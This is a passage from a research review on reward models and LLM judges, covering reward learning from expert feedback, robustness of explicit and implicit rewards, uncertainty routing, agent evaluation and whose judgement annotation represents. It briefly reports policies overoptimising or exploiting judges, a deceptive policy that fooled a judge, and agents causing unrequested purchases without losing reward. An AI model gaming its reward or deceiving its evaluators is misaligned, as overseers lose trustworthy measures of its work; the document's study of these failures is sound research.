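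An expert's comments on particular answers can convey a taste that a short list of principles leaves out. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (May 2026) built rewards from such comments by either putting the guidance into a judge's prompt or fine-tuning the judge on it. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan first experiments for research proposals on AI alignment. Each judge started from the same model as the policy it scored. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert and wrote a critique of each answer, along with a score out of 100.

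Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. This took on the order of 100,000 expert evaluations, far more than a person could provide. The other rewards need fewer expert evaluations, and the table shows how much of the gain each one recovered.

| How the judge learned the standard | Stories | Research plans | When the reward was refreshed |
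|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's grading prompt only | 8% | 39% | Never |
| Rubrics written from the expert's comments | up to 35% | about 35% | When the expert's scores fell, with a check every 50 steps |
| Graded examples for each task, in the prompt | about 35% | no improvement | Over four rounds for stories |
| Fine-tuning on comments, smaller batches | about 80% | 100% | Every 500 steps for stories, 250 for plans |
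| Fine-tuning on comments, larger batches | 100% | 100% | Every 800 steps for stories, 250 for plans |

The expert's grading prompt already described a taste for logical coherence and technical skill, and a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musings. Given the same prompt, the small Qwen judge recovered only 8% of the gain. Rubrics helped because they spelled out what the judge had been missing. Ye and Benton rewrote them as the policy changed, but nearly all of the improvement in the stories came from the first version. For Haiku, rubrics did no better than the original prompt.

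Fine-tuning recovered far more. The smallest version for stories trained the judge on 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more at each refresh, while the largest used 20,000 and then 10,000. The refreshes mattered, because policies trained from scratch recovered the full gain with the second and third judges but not with the first, which was trained only on the untrained policy's stories.

These fine-tuned judges were generative reward models. Ye and Benton also trained a judge with a scalar head on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as the largest version. The policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps after every refresh. A judge trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. The advantage over prompting therefore comes from training on written comments, and a conventional reward model might not have it.

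The experiment mixes differences in taste with differences in ability. An 8-billion-parameter judge may already treat clichés as bad but fail to detect them, and fine-tuning could improve its detection without changing its values. Haiku and its expert also come from the same developer, so Haiku may have shared many of the expert's standards from the start, which would help explain why the plain prompt worked so much better for it. A Claude model's taste in fiction is probably not unusual for a language model, and the writers' liking for a certain kind of ending could be harder to teach. With only one or two runs per method, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

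The time needed would also be a problem for a small community. If a member took ten minutes to write each critique, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours.

A method that needs fewer resources changes the judge's activations instead of its weights. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) needs at most 130 labelled examples. It records the average output of each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, as the model reaches the correct verdict on those examples. A search then finds the heads whose averages best represent the standard. To score a new answer, the method inserts these averages into the model, asks whether the answer meets the criteria, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

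On the original RewardBench, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 72.0% to 77.2%. Putting eight examples in the prompt instead gave 74.6%, and fine-tuning a small set of added weights on the same 130 examples gave 73.6%. But the method reached 76.1% with only 12 examples, and RewardBench mostly tests familiar standards, so much of the gain may come from making the model a better judge in general rather than from teaching it new standards.

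A second test comes closer to measuring whether a model can change its standard. It pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that is longer, better formatted or more positive in tone. When the wrong answer was longer, the unaltered Qwen model picked the correct one only 1.4% of the time, and eight examples in the prompt raised this to 8.7%. Asking for the probability of "Yes" without any examples gave 17.7%, and inserting activations from 80 examples gave 78.4%. Inserted activations can evidently overcome a strong leaning toward longer answers. The method may not explain the whole difference between 8.7% and 78.4%, however, because the prompt held far fewer examples.

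It is less certain what the model learned from the examples. The correct answer was the shorter one in all 80, so the model may have learned to prefer short answers, and the paper doesn't test it on pairs in which the longer answer is right. The writers would run the same risk with 80 pairs in which the better critique is always the blunter one. The paper also doesn't test the model on unseen written principles, so a new value would need its own examples. The method requires access to a model's internal activations, which rules out most commercial judges.

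### What else changes

Making an assistant franker may change other things about it, and this can begin in the scoring prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the same prompt, even when the answer stays the same. Adding a line about frankness could therefore change the marks for accuracy. Scoring each criterion in a separate call would avoid this but cost more.

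Side effects also appear in the trained policy. Sun and colleagues trained Llama 2 for 20 to 50 steps with different sets of principles and tested it on multiple-choice questions. Training with principles about harmlessness raised its accuracy on harmlessness questions from 91% to 93%, but lowered it from 90% to 86% on helpfulness questions and from 88% to 77% on miscellaneous questions. Sun and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller changes may not be reliable.

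Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured such effects across the ten values in Schwartz's theory. Their dataset has 29,568 combinations of an everyday scene, a value and an action that supports or violates it. Models judged the actions on a five-point scale before and after an attempt to strengthen or suppress one value. For each scene, this gives a shift in every value:

δ(v) = score for v after − score for v before

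Chen and Shen then calculated how strongly the shifts in each pair of values correlate across scenes, and combined the correlations into one number, the tax. A high tax means that the values moved together, whether or not the movement was harmful. For example, a model that became both kinder and fairer would also have a high tax.

They first steered four models with two, four or eight examples in the prompt. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gain on the target value ranged from 0.83 for suppressing hedonism in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to −0.18 for suppressing stimulation in GPT-4o-mini, which they count as a failure. So a prompt can fail to convey even a value with a common name, and can apparently move a model in the wrong direction. The tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. If the published formula leaves out each value's correlation with itself, as scores this low imply, a tax of 0.1 corresponds to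 a typical correlation of only about 0.03 between two values, so the average coupling is weak, although some pairs were more closely linked. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values that moved most with others, and judgements about such values also tended to become more extreme.

Chen and Shen's figures allow a comparison of prompting with training for suppressing one value, power, in one model, Qwen3 4B.

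| Method | Gain on the target value | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with eight examples | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| DPO, best checkpoint | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best checkpoint | 0.029 | 0.112 |

DPO changed the target value somewhat more than the prompt did, but the other values also shifted slightly more along with it. Supervised fine-tuning barely worked, and four of its six checkpoints moved in the wrong direction. (Chen and Shen write that fine-tuning produced the higher gain, but their own figures contradict this.) These methods changed the model that gave the judgements, with no separate scorer, so they correspond only loosely to rewriting a judge's prompt or retraining a reward model. For the writers, the figures suggest that both routes have side effects, and that tests of the franker assistant should cover more than its frankness.

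## Which holds up in an unfamiliar situation?

The writers changed their standard while their questions stayed the same. The reverse happens with a travel assistant. Its developers always want accurate answers that do what the user asked, and they collect preference pairs about ordinary travel questions in English. Later the assistant has to answer in French, and then to book trips itself through dozens of steps. The standard still applies, but the new cases don't resemble the labelled ones.

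A reward model can fail in an unfamiliar situation if the accurate answers in its training data also tended to have headings. Suppose it learned to add 1 point for accuracy and 1.5 for headings. It ranks pairs correctly as long as the accurate answer is the one with headings, but it scores a wrong answer with headings half a point higher than an accurate answer without them.

RM-Bench includes comparisons of this kind, in which the style favours the worse answer. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading Skywork reward model is right on 46.6% of the hard comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model prompted as a judge, is right on 78.9%. Rewording alone can also cause errors. *reWordBench* (2025) found that the top reward models on the original RewardBench were all brittle under small changes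 that preserved an answer's meaning or the correct ranking.

A reasoning judge can compare an answer with a stated principle, so it doesn't need a labelled case that resembles the new one. But it can't apply the principle without the relevant facts. For example, it can't check that a booking matches the user's dates, as a rule might require, if the record doesn't show which dates the website booked.

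### Two rewards from the same pairs

How much a reward model depends on exact wording is partly determined by how it computes the score. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared explicit rewards, which are the scores from a scalar head, with implicit rewards. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

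Their explanation starts with a single training step on one pair. If the activations stay fixed and only the scalar head changes, the explicit score of a new answer changes in proportion to:

h(new) · [ h(preferred) − h(rejected) ]

Training an explicit reward model to score the preferred answer higher usually raises the score of a paraphrase too, because the two have similar activations even if they share few words. The implicit reward of a paraphrase can fall, because making "yes" more probable at some point in an answer takes probability away from other words that would fit there, such as "certainly". Razin and colleagues prove that in the extreme case of one-token answers and fixed activations, the implicit reward ranks only half of the pairs of unseen tokens correctly, however long training lasts. The explicit reward can rank these pairs correctly if the activations separate good answers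 from bad ones.

They tested this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement, and labelled four ways of agreeing as better than four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward learned the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was always correct and the implicit reward was correct about 2% of the time. This is far below chance, which suggests that training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction, as the explanation predicts.

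The difference was smaller on ordinary data. The table shows average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same, with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
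| Mathematics | Similar to the training data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward did better than the implicit reward on new wording, but not on new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit reward was ten points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. After training on mathematics, neither reward did much better on chat and code than guessing, so near-perfect accuracy on one subject doesn't predict accuracy on another. The translated answers were in French and Spanish, which are common in pretraining text, so the results are weak evidence about rarer languages.

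The experiments also count against some other explanations. One is that an implicit reward must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward recognised valid routes 99.3% of the time, though the same model couldn't write any. Another possible cause, which Puri and Prakash pointed out, is that an explicit reward uses only the last token's activation. Training explicit rewards on the activations of all the answer's tokens didn't remove the gap.

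The main conclusions for explicit rewards also held for a model trained to generate a verdict on whether an answer is good, with the probability of "Yes" as its score. Like a prompted judge, such a model reads the answer before scoring it.

### Learning from unlabelled answers

Preference labels are scarce for a new kind of request, but a developer can easily generate unlabelled answers. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on such answers before using any preference labels. In the first stage, the model is given a request and learns to write two different answers to it. In the second, it is given a request with two answers and learns to output "A" or "B" for the better one. They call the model generative because its verdict is a predicted token, though it doesn't write out any reasoning.

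The second stage treats each label as only 90% certain, a technique called label smoothing. If A is the preferred answer, and z_A and z_B are the model's raw scores for the two letters, the loss is:

−log σ(z_A − z_B) + 0.1 · (z_A − z_B)

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises a large gap between the scores. The total is lowest at a gap of 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% preference, so training doesn't reward greater certainty than that.

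The trained models in the table all started from Llama 3.1 8B and used the same 400,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. GRAM's first training stage used those pairs without labels. HHH Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Scorer | Unified Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench | HHH Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative, second stage only | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
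| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | not reported | 84.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4, prompted | not reported | 86.0% | 90.0% |

The scalar reward model did better than the simpler generative one on familiar pairs and worse on both unfamiliar tests. Wang and colleagues think a scalar model overfits more easily because the generative one has the harder task of reading two answers and an instruction together. The two prompted judges, both old models by now, were within a point of GRAM on RewardBench and about five points ahead on HHH Alignment. These figures don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that prompting a strong model isn't enough.

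The first stage clearly helped, however. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained models to judge summaries using 5,000 labelled pairs. Accuracy was 56.5% without the first stage, 67.4% with 100,000 unlabelled pairs that included no summaries, and 74.7% when all the unlabelled pairs were summaries. More than half of the improvement came from pairs for other tasks. The rest required answers of the new kind, which the travel assistant's developers could generate before anyone labelled them.

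GRAM also seemed to resist overoptimisation when it chose among up to 244 answers. But the quality of those answers was measured with another reward model, as it was for *GRAM-R²* (2025), a follow-up that adds written reasoning. Neither result shows that people would have preferred the chosen answers.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge

Some pairs will still be unlike anything in a reward model's training data. Xu and colleagues try to detect these pairs and send only those to a slower, stronger judge.

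The reward model takes two answers together and estimates the difference in reward between them. Scoring each answer separately would make uncertainty hard to measure, because reward models can give different scores even when they give the same differences for every pair.

A stronger judge can do little where people disagree, so Xu and colleagues try to measure only the uncertainty that comes from a lack of similar training data. They use a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which limits how much some of the model's layers can distort distances, so that unfamiliar text should produce unfamiliar activations. Fixed random functions then turn the activation at the last token into a list of features, φ, and their weighted sum gives a first estimate of the difference, g.

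After training, one more pass through the data builds a matrix Σ, which records how well the training pairs covered each direction in the space of features. For a new pair, the uncertainty u and the final difference are:

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

difference = g / u

Here λ is a scaling constant. The value of u is close to 1 for a familiar pair and grows as the features move into directions the training pairs covered poorly. For example, if g is 2, the preference is 88% for a familiar pair with u = 1 and 81% for an unfamiliar pair with u = 1.4.

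If u is above a chosen threshold, the system discards the reward model's estimate and prompts DeepSeek-R1 to pick the better answer or declare a tie. It treats a clear verdict as a nearly certain preference and a tie as a difference of zero.

Xu and colleagues trained the reward model from Llama 3.1 8B on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, a collection of human comparisons. For unfamiliar data, they used RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and RM-Bench (11,943 pairs). Average uncertainty was higher on both than on HelpSteer2, and the reward model was less accurate on the pairs with higher uncertainty. The table compares sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

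| Share of pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench, most uncertain | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, most uncertain | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 2% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 9% to 11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24% to 27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42% to 44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

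Routing by uncertainty achieved 86% of the possible gain on RewardBench with 42% of the judge calls, and 69% of the possible gain on RM-Bench with 44% of the calls. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but the method still saved time. On RewardBench it scored 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach about the same score.

Most of the gain on RM-Bench came from mathematics and code. With 44% of the pairs routed to the judge, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% on mathematics, but only from 91.2% to 92.7% on safety, where the judge alone scored 92.0%. So the judge's advantage in these tests is mainly in subjects with checkable answers. On the hard comparisons, the same amount of routing gave 65.3%, well below the 78.9% the judge scored alone. Many of the pairs that the reward model got wrong because of style were evidently classed as familiar, and so were not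 routed to the judge.

Sending uncertain pairs to the judge improved the trained policy only slightly. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 requests, sampling four answers to each. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when 18% of pairs went to the judge based on uncertainty. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 25.4% to 26.5%. Judge models decided the winners in both tests. When about 6% of pairs went to the judge at random, the Arena-Hard win rate was 26.5%, lower than with the reward model alone. A few verdicts from a better judge are unlikely to do that much harm, so differences of one or two points may be chance.

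### Judging an agent's work

When the travel assistant books a trip, the scorer has to assess a run, which is the whole record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. The record may not show whether the booking succeeded, even though that is a matter of fact.

In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents. GPT-4o, the most precise of the judges tested, identified 83.1% of the real successes, and the experts agreed with 69.8% of the runs it marked as successful. These figures imply that it would mark about 119 runs as successful for every 100 real successes. The fixed rules that most of these web-agent benchmarks use would mark about 67, because a rule can miss a valid solution that its author didn't foresee.

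The experts could open the website when the screenshots were unclear, while the judges had only the agent's actions and reasoning and, usually, the final page. Missing information doesn't fully explain the judges' errors, since GPT-4o mini's precision was 60.7% without the final page and only 62.1% with both a screenshot and a text version of it. The model may have relied mostly on the agent's account of what it had done.

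*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 of these runs. The judges that generate text were more cautious, with a precision of 77% to 89%, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successes. They were poor at detecting side effects, such as purchases the user hadn't requested. Their F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of cases found, were 27% to 34%. These figures are rough because only 19 of the runs had side effects, but an agent trained on such verdicts could often cause damage without losing reward.

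*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included conventional reward models among its scorers. The scorers had to pick the better run in each of 1,171 pairs. The table shows some of the results, with an average over seven categories.

| Scorer | Type | Hard planning over several turns | Recovery from errors | Safety refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf-ORM 70B | Reward model | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 69.2% |
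| Skywork V2 8B, built on Qwen3 | Reward model | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% | 66.5% |
| RRM 32B | Generative reward model | 62.1% | 67.2% | 60.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | Prompted judge | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 68.5% |

The best judge and the best reward model were less than a point apart on average. Reward models did well on recovery from errors, where an error message gives an explicit signal. GPT-5 was far ahead on safety refusals but below chance on the hardest planning problems, though these categories contain only 51 and 73 pairs.

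Accuracy fell sharply on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens, and fell most for prompted judges, which had to read both runs at once. But no single run in the dataset reaches 30,000 tokens, so very few pairs can be that long. The drop suggests that long runs may be a problem, but there are too few long pairs to measure its size reliably.

Although the judges could reason, they also had their own shortcuts based on surface features. They rewarded unnecessary tool calls, apparently as a sign of effort, and gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. If a user changed the travel dates halfway through, a weak judge might favour the run that completed the original plan.

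The labels in this test came from a panel of language models, so a judge may score well partly because it resembles the panel. Two people checked 291 of the pairs and largely agreed with each other, but the published agreement figures don't show how often the two agreed with the panel.

Other research on agents relies on a single model to judge success. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) bases its task success rate on GPT-4o's judgement of the record, and *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) uses a prompted judge to decide whether an agent completed a synthetic task. A higher success rate in such work can mean that the agents improved or that their records became more convincing to the judge.

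### Moral dilemmas

People may disagree about a moral dilemma even when they have complete information. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models made the same choice as human voters on 62% to 88% of 100 dilemmas. Where they differed, a model might have reasoned badly or sided with a large minority of voters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision on 16% of the dilemmas depending on whether the prompt described the consequences.

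Average agreement with people can hide disagreement in the cases that matter most here. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how models and people allocate donated kidneys, and found that models could seem aligned in clear cases while diverging sharply in contested ones. A simple test also counts a confident verdict for the majority view as correct, even if people split 60 to 40. Training can increase this confidence. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that using models' own verdicts to reward their moral arguments made them more decisive but also easier to sway.

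These results concern models that answer in words. A conventional reward model would also rank two answers to a new dilemma, but with few similar pairs in its training data, its scores would probably depend on its base model's biases and the answers' style. Routing by uncertainty might send the dilemma to a stronger judge, but the method doesn't check that judge's verdict.

Researchers can test whether an answer raises the relevant considerations without having to choose a correct verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) does this with written criteria, and a model judge decides whether an answer meets each one. The best judge, GPT-5, had an F1 score of 77.5% against the reference labels in its weakest category. GPT-OSS-120B scored 76.3% at about an eightieth of the cost, so MoReBench used it for the main experiments.

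*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) asks models to write their own criteria for 100 of these cases, and the same judge decides whether each philosopher's point appears among them. If a point is missing, the model may have overlooked something morally relevant, or the judge may not have recognised the point in different words.

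## Whose judgement is it, and why should it count?

Every accuracy figure measures how often the verdicts of a judge or reward model match somebody's labels. It can't show why those labels should decide how a language model behaves. Whether a developer can replace the labellers with a model depends on why the labellers' judgement counted.

### Three roles for an annotator

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators, the people who label answers, can play. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the evidence role, they supply information the designers lack, about facts, such as the right dose of a medicine, or about what a community believes or prefers. In the authority role, they have the right to decide what the model should do because of who they are, much as a legislature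 does, and their decision doesn't have to match any independent standard.

The roles matter most when annotators and designers disagree. Suppose most annotators think an assistant should stay out of a political argument, but its designers think it should take a side. If the annotators are only extending the designers' judgement, they have made a mistake and the designers can overrule them. If they are supplying evidence, the designers have a reason to change their minds. If the annotators have authority, the designers have a reason to comply even if they still disagree.

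Coyne doubts that any single annotator has authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by them. Because the developer pays the annotators and writes their instructions, their independence is doubtful. Coyne replies that governments create agencies that operate independently of the government. But such agencies usually have a legal basis, while a developer can drop a voluntary arrangement with its annotators.

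Real projects often mix the roles. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning their model to "our preferences", and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Both facts fit using annotators to extend the designers' own judgement. But they also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, which makes sense only if annotators know something the designers don't. In an early Anthropic project on human feedback, researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but then discussed hard cases with them in a shared chat channel, which made the crowdworkers' judgement less independent.

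Vague instructions make it less clear whose judgement a label reflects. An annotator told to check that an answer is harmless may apply the company's standard, the public's or their own. Coyne suspects that this explains some of the disagreement among annotators. A more serious problem arises when a developer screens annotators for agreement with itself and then presents their labels as an independent view. Responsibility for the model's behaviour then seems to shift to people who had little say in it.

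### Putting a model in the annotator's place

Replacing annotators with a model makes the most sense when their role is only to apply the designers' judgement on the designers' behalf. A prompted judge that follows the designers' instructions more consistently than annotators do is then a better stand-in, and nobody loses any say in the outcome. The designers can compare its verdicts with their own and reword the prompt where they differ.

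A judge can also supply evidence, but combining several of its verdicts helps less than combining several people's. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. Five verdicts sampled from one judge tend to share the same mistakes, so taking their majority improves accuracy much less. When the evidence concerns a community's preferences, the judge can only predict them, and the developer still has to check the prediction by asking some of the community's members.

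A model can't fill the authority role, because it isn't a member of the public and nobody chose it as a representative. Even a model that perfectly predicted how a representative panel would vote would only provide evidence about the vote.

A reward model trained on human labels predicts how the annotators would have judged answers they never saw. If the annotators had authority, they used it only on the pairs they labelled. The model's predictions also reflect biases from the base model that no annotator approved.

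Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each kind of question. The last column of the table adds what a prompted judge could do in each case.

| Question | Role Coyne recommends | What a prompted judge could do |
|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Extension | Apply the tone the developer chose |
| Is the stated dose of a medicine correct? | Evidence about a fact | Give a verdict that experts can check |
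| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's standards | Predict the community's view, subject to a survey |
| Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | Apply a rule that a representative group chose |

The last recommendation is debatable. Coyne accepts that the question about the election has a factual answer and lets the public decide only whether to give that answer, but a majority could choose to withhold a fact. Separate procedures also don't settle how much weight each kind of judgement should get when they conflict. Coyne says developers can likewise ask whether designers, evidence or a representative group should set these weights.

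Constitutional AI combines two of the roles. The designers extend their own judgement by choosing the principles, and the judge interprets the wording using its pretraining text, which is a kind of evidence about how people use those words. Coyne thinks this combination is often incoherent because the two standards compete. The combination works if the designers want the judge to apply an outside standard, such as avoiding what most people would find offensive. It is riskier if they use a word like "harmful" in a special sense, because the judge may apply the ordinary one.

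### Do a model's moral answers specify human values?

An older dispute concerns how much a model's moral verdicts should count as evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had long argued that giving a powerful machine the right objective would be very hard. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre. The building explodes and throws her out, granting a wish that left out nearly everything the person cared about.

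Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made part of this problem easier. Specifying human values, in his sense, requires an explicit function that people can use to find out how good any outcome is. A machine that understands human values doesn't necessarily provide one, because it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would openly answer questions about which outcomes were good, about as reliably as an ordinary person. Barnett concluded that developers would soon be able to use a model's answers as an adequate value function, and that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than they had before. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment as a whole was easy.

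Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to be able to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting those values into the machine's preferences, because a system can know what people want without caring about it. Another participant argued that training tends to correct false beliefs because they make a system fail at many tasks, whereas a system with the wrong goal can still be good at physics or economics. A critic answered that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalise bad conduct just as they penalise false predictions.

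Barnett answered that he had already separated knowing from caring and was making a claim only about specification. Soares disputed that claim too. He agreed that a model could work out what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but he thought that answering such questions as well as a person does would not identify what is "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning goals that would still be good if a very powerful system pursued them. For that, he looked to ideas such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer. One commenter suggested that by "human values" Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what they would endorse after such reflection.

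Barnett objected that ordinary people can't describe the results of that reflection either. He argued that if people may specify them indirectly, for instance by telling a machine to find out what humanity would want on reflection, a model can give the same instruction. Soares accepted that careful people could specify values indirectly, but argued that it matters whose reflection the instruction refers to, and that small errors in how a model represents human reflection could lead to very different outcomes. As a test, he predicted that upcoming models trained only on text from before 1990 would not make such indirect proposals on their own.

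A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept his main conclusion. He wrote that many people around 2015 expected a general AI system to pursue a flawed goal literally, whatever the consequences, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. One reviewer of the essay thought people had changed their minds since 2007 about how hard it would be to extract approximate human values, while another thought the discussion had failed to make progress. People still dispute what MIRI's researchers originally claimed, but the answer has little bearing on how developers should train a model today.

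The more important disagreement is whether human-level answers are good enough when a powerful system optimises for them. In direct scoring, a prompted judge has almost the same job Barnett described, so the experiments on heavy training bear on his claim. A judge can give sensible verdicts on familiar answers and still reward bad ones that training discovers, as happened with Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy. Barnett's definition of the problem required a function that a machine could optimise safely, and prompted judges don't yet meet it. But he said only that GPT-4 was probably on the way to a solution, and the experiments don't rule that out. The experiments also mostly exposed failures to detect deception or mistakes, so they can't show whether a judge that was never fooled would still value the wrong things.

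### When annotators disagree

Coyne argues that agreement among annotators, which developers often treat as a sign of good labels, is a reliable sign only for some annotator roles. If annotators are reporting a fact or copying the designers' view, disagreement usually means that some of them are wrong. If they represent a community, disagreement may accurately reflect its members' views, and removing the outliers would make the labels less accurate.

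Even if the labels record how annotators split, the trained policy may not reflect that split. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the policy starts out equally likely to give either. If a reward model fits that split, a policy trained to the balance point with β = 1 gives A 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time. A developer who chooses β only to get higher scores therefore also determines how often the policy gives the minority's answer.

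A majority result is harder to defend if the same 30% of people lose on every question. Coyne notes that people who lose a vote have more reason to accept majority rule when they have a chance of winning others. One alternative is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their system predicts how each annotator would label a case. The developer still has to decide whose judgement counts, but does so visibly, by choosing which groups make up the jury and in what proportions.

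A prompted judge's probabilities look like a reward model's but mean something different. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.7, that reflects the model's own uncertainty or its sensitivity to the prompt. It doesn't mean 70% of people would choose A, unless a developer has checked the judge's probabilities against a survey.

### What people can inspect and contest

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference data leave a model's values unstated, while a constitution is a text that people can read, cite and dispute. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* similarly argues that written principles are more transparent than RLHF and make public deliberation easier.

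The text of a constitution doesn't show how the judge will interpret it. Suppose a constitution includes a principle against disrespecting religious beliefs, and the judge marks down a joke about a saint. A critic can quote the principle and argue that it is too broad, but can't see why the judge counted this joke as disrespectful. The judge's written explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. To challenge the interpretation, people need access to the judge to try other jokes and compare the results.

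Labels record what people decided about particular answers, but usually not why, and a typical dataset gives only one combined verdict per pair of answers. If the developer keeps each annotator's label and some information about their background, critics can combine the labels under another rule or check which groups are repeatedly outvoted. A prompted judge leaves no such record because no annotators labelled the answers. Coyne also mentions Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model extracts written principles from people's labels. Critics could then debate those principles, although they are again a model's interpretation.

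Researchers seldom publish enough for readers to tell whose judgements shaped a model. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 highly cited papers from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 91% didn't say which group's values the model should follow, and only 29 papers gave the number of human raters. The reviewers worry that model judges and synthetic data will remove some of the remaining ways to contest a model's values. Their sample grew out of four well-known papers, three of them on learning from human feedback, so it may not represent the whole field. They also agreed only about 80% of the time on whether a paper said whose values it meant. Still, human labels don't seem automatically more accountable than a model judge's verdicts, since readers often can't tell who the human raters were.

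### Cultural defaults

When a developer doesn't specify whose standard to apply, the model's training text supplies one. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson et al., 2026) studied this by asking a 2021 version of GPT-3, which had received very little alignment training, to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. The summaries sometimes reversed the values in the originals. They presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal as a call for immigration control, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminism as dating advice based on fixed ideas about the sexes. Texts from the United Nations and UNESCO changed less, perhaps because they were written to be acceptable to many countries.

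The result matters for judges because the model changed the original values even though they were in the prompt. A judge that did the same could interpret a principle from one culture using the assumptions of another. But this GPT-3 is now outdated. It had not been trained to follow instructions, and it was writing summaries rather than choosing between answers.

Newer models also have political leanings. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, which found that language models have "highly concentrated political values" and coherent preferences about which policies governments should adopt. It also found that the more capable a model is, the better its values fit utility theory, the economists' model of consistent choice. Smart and colleagues find this unsurprising, because developers train the models with methods based on that theory.

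Concentrated values are a particular problem in a judge because it can apply the same leaning to every pair. A pool of annotators may also be unrepresentative, but its members can disagree. Writing the intended standard into the prompt should help, though perhaps only partly when that standard conflicts with the judge's own leaning.

### Constitutions drafted with public input

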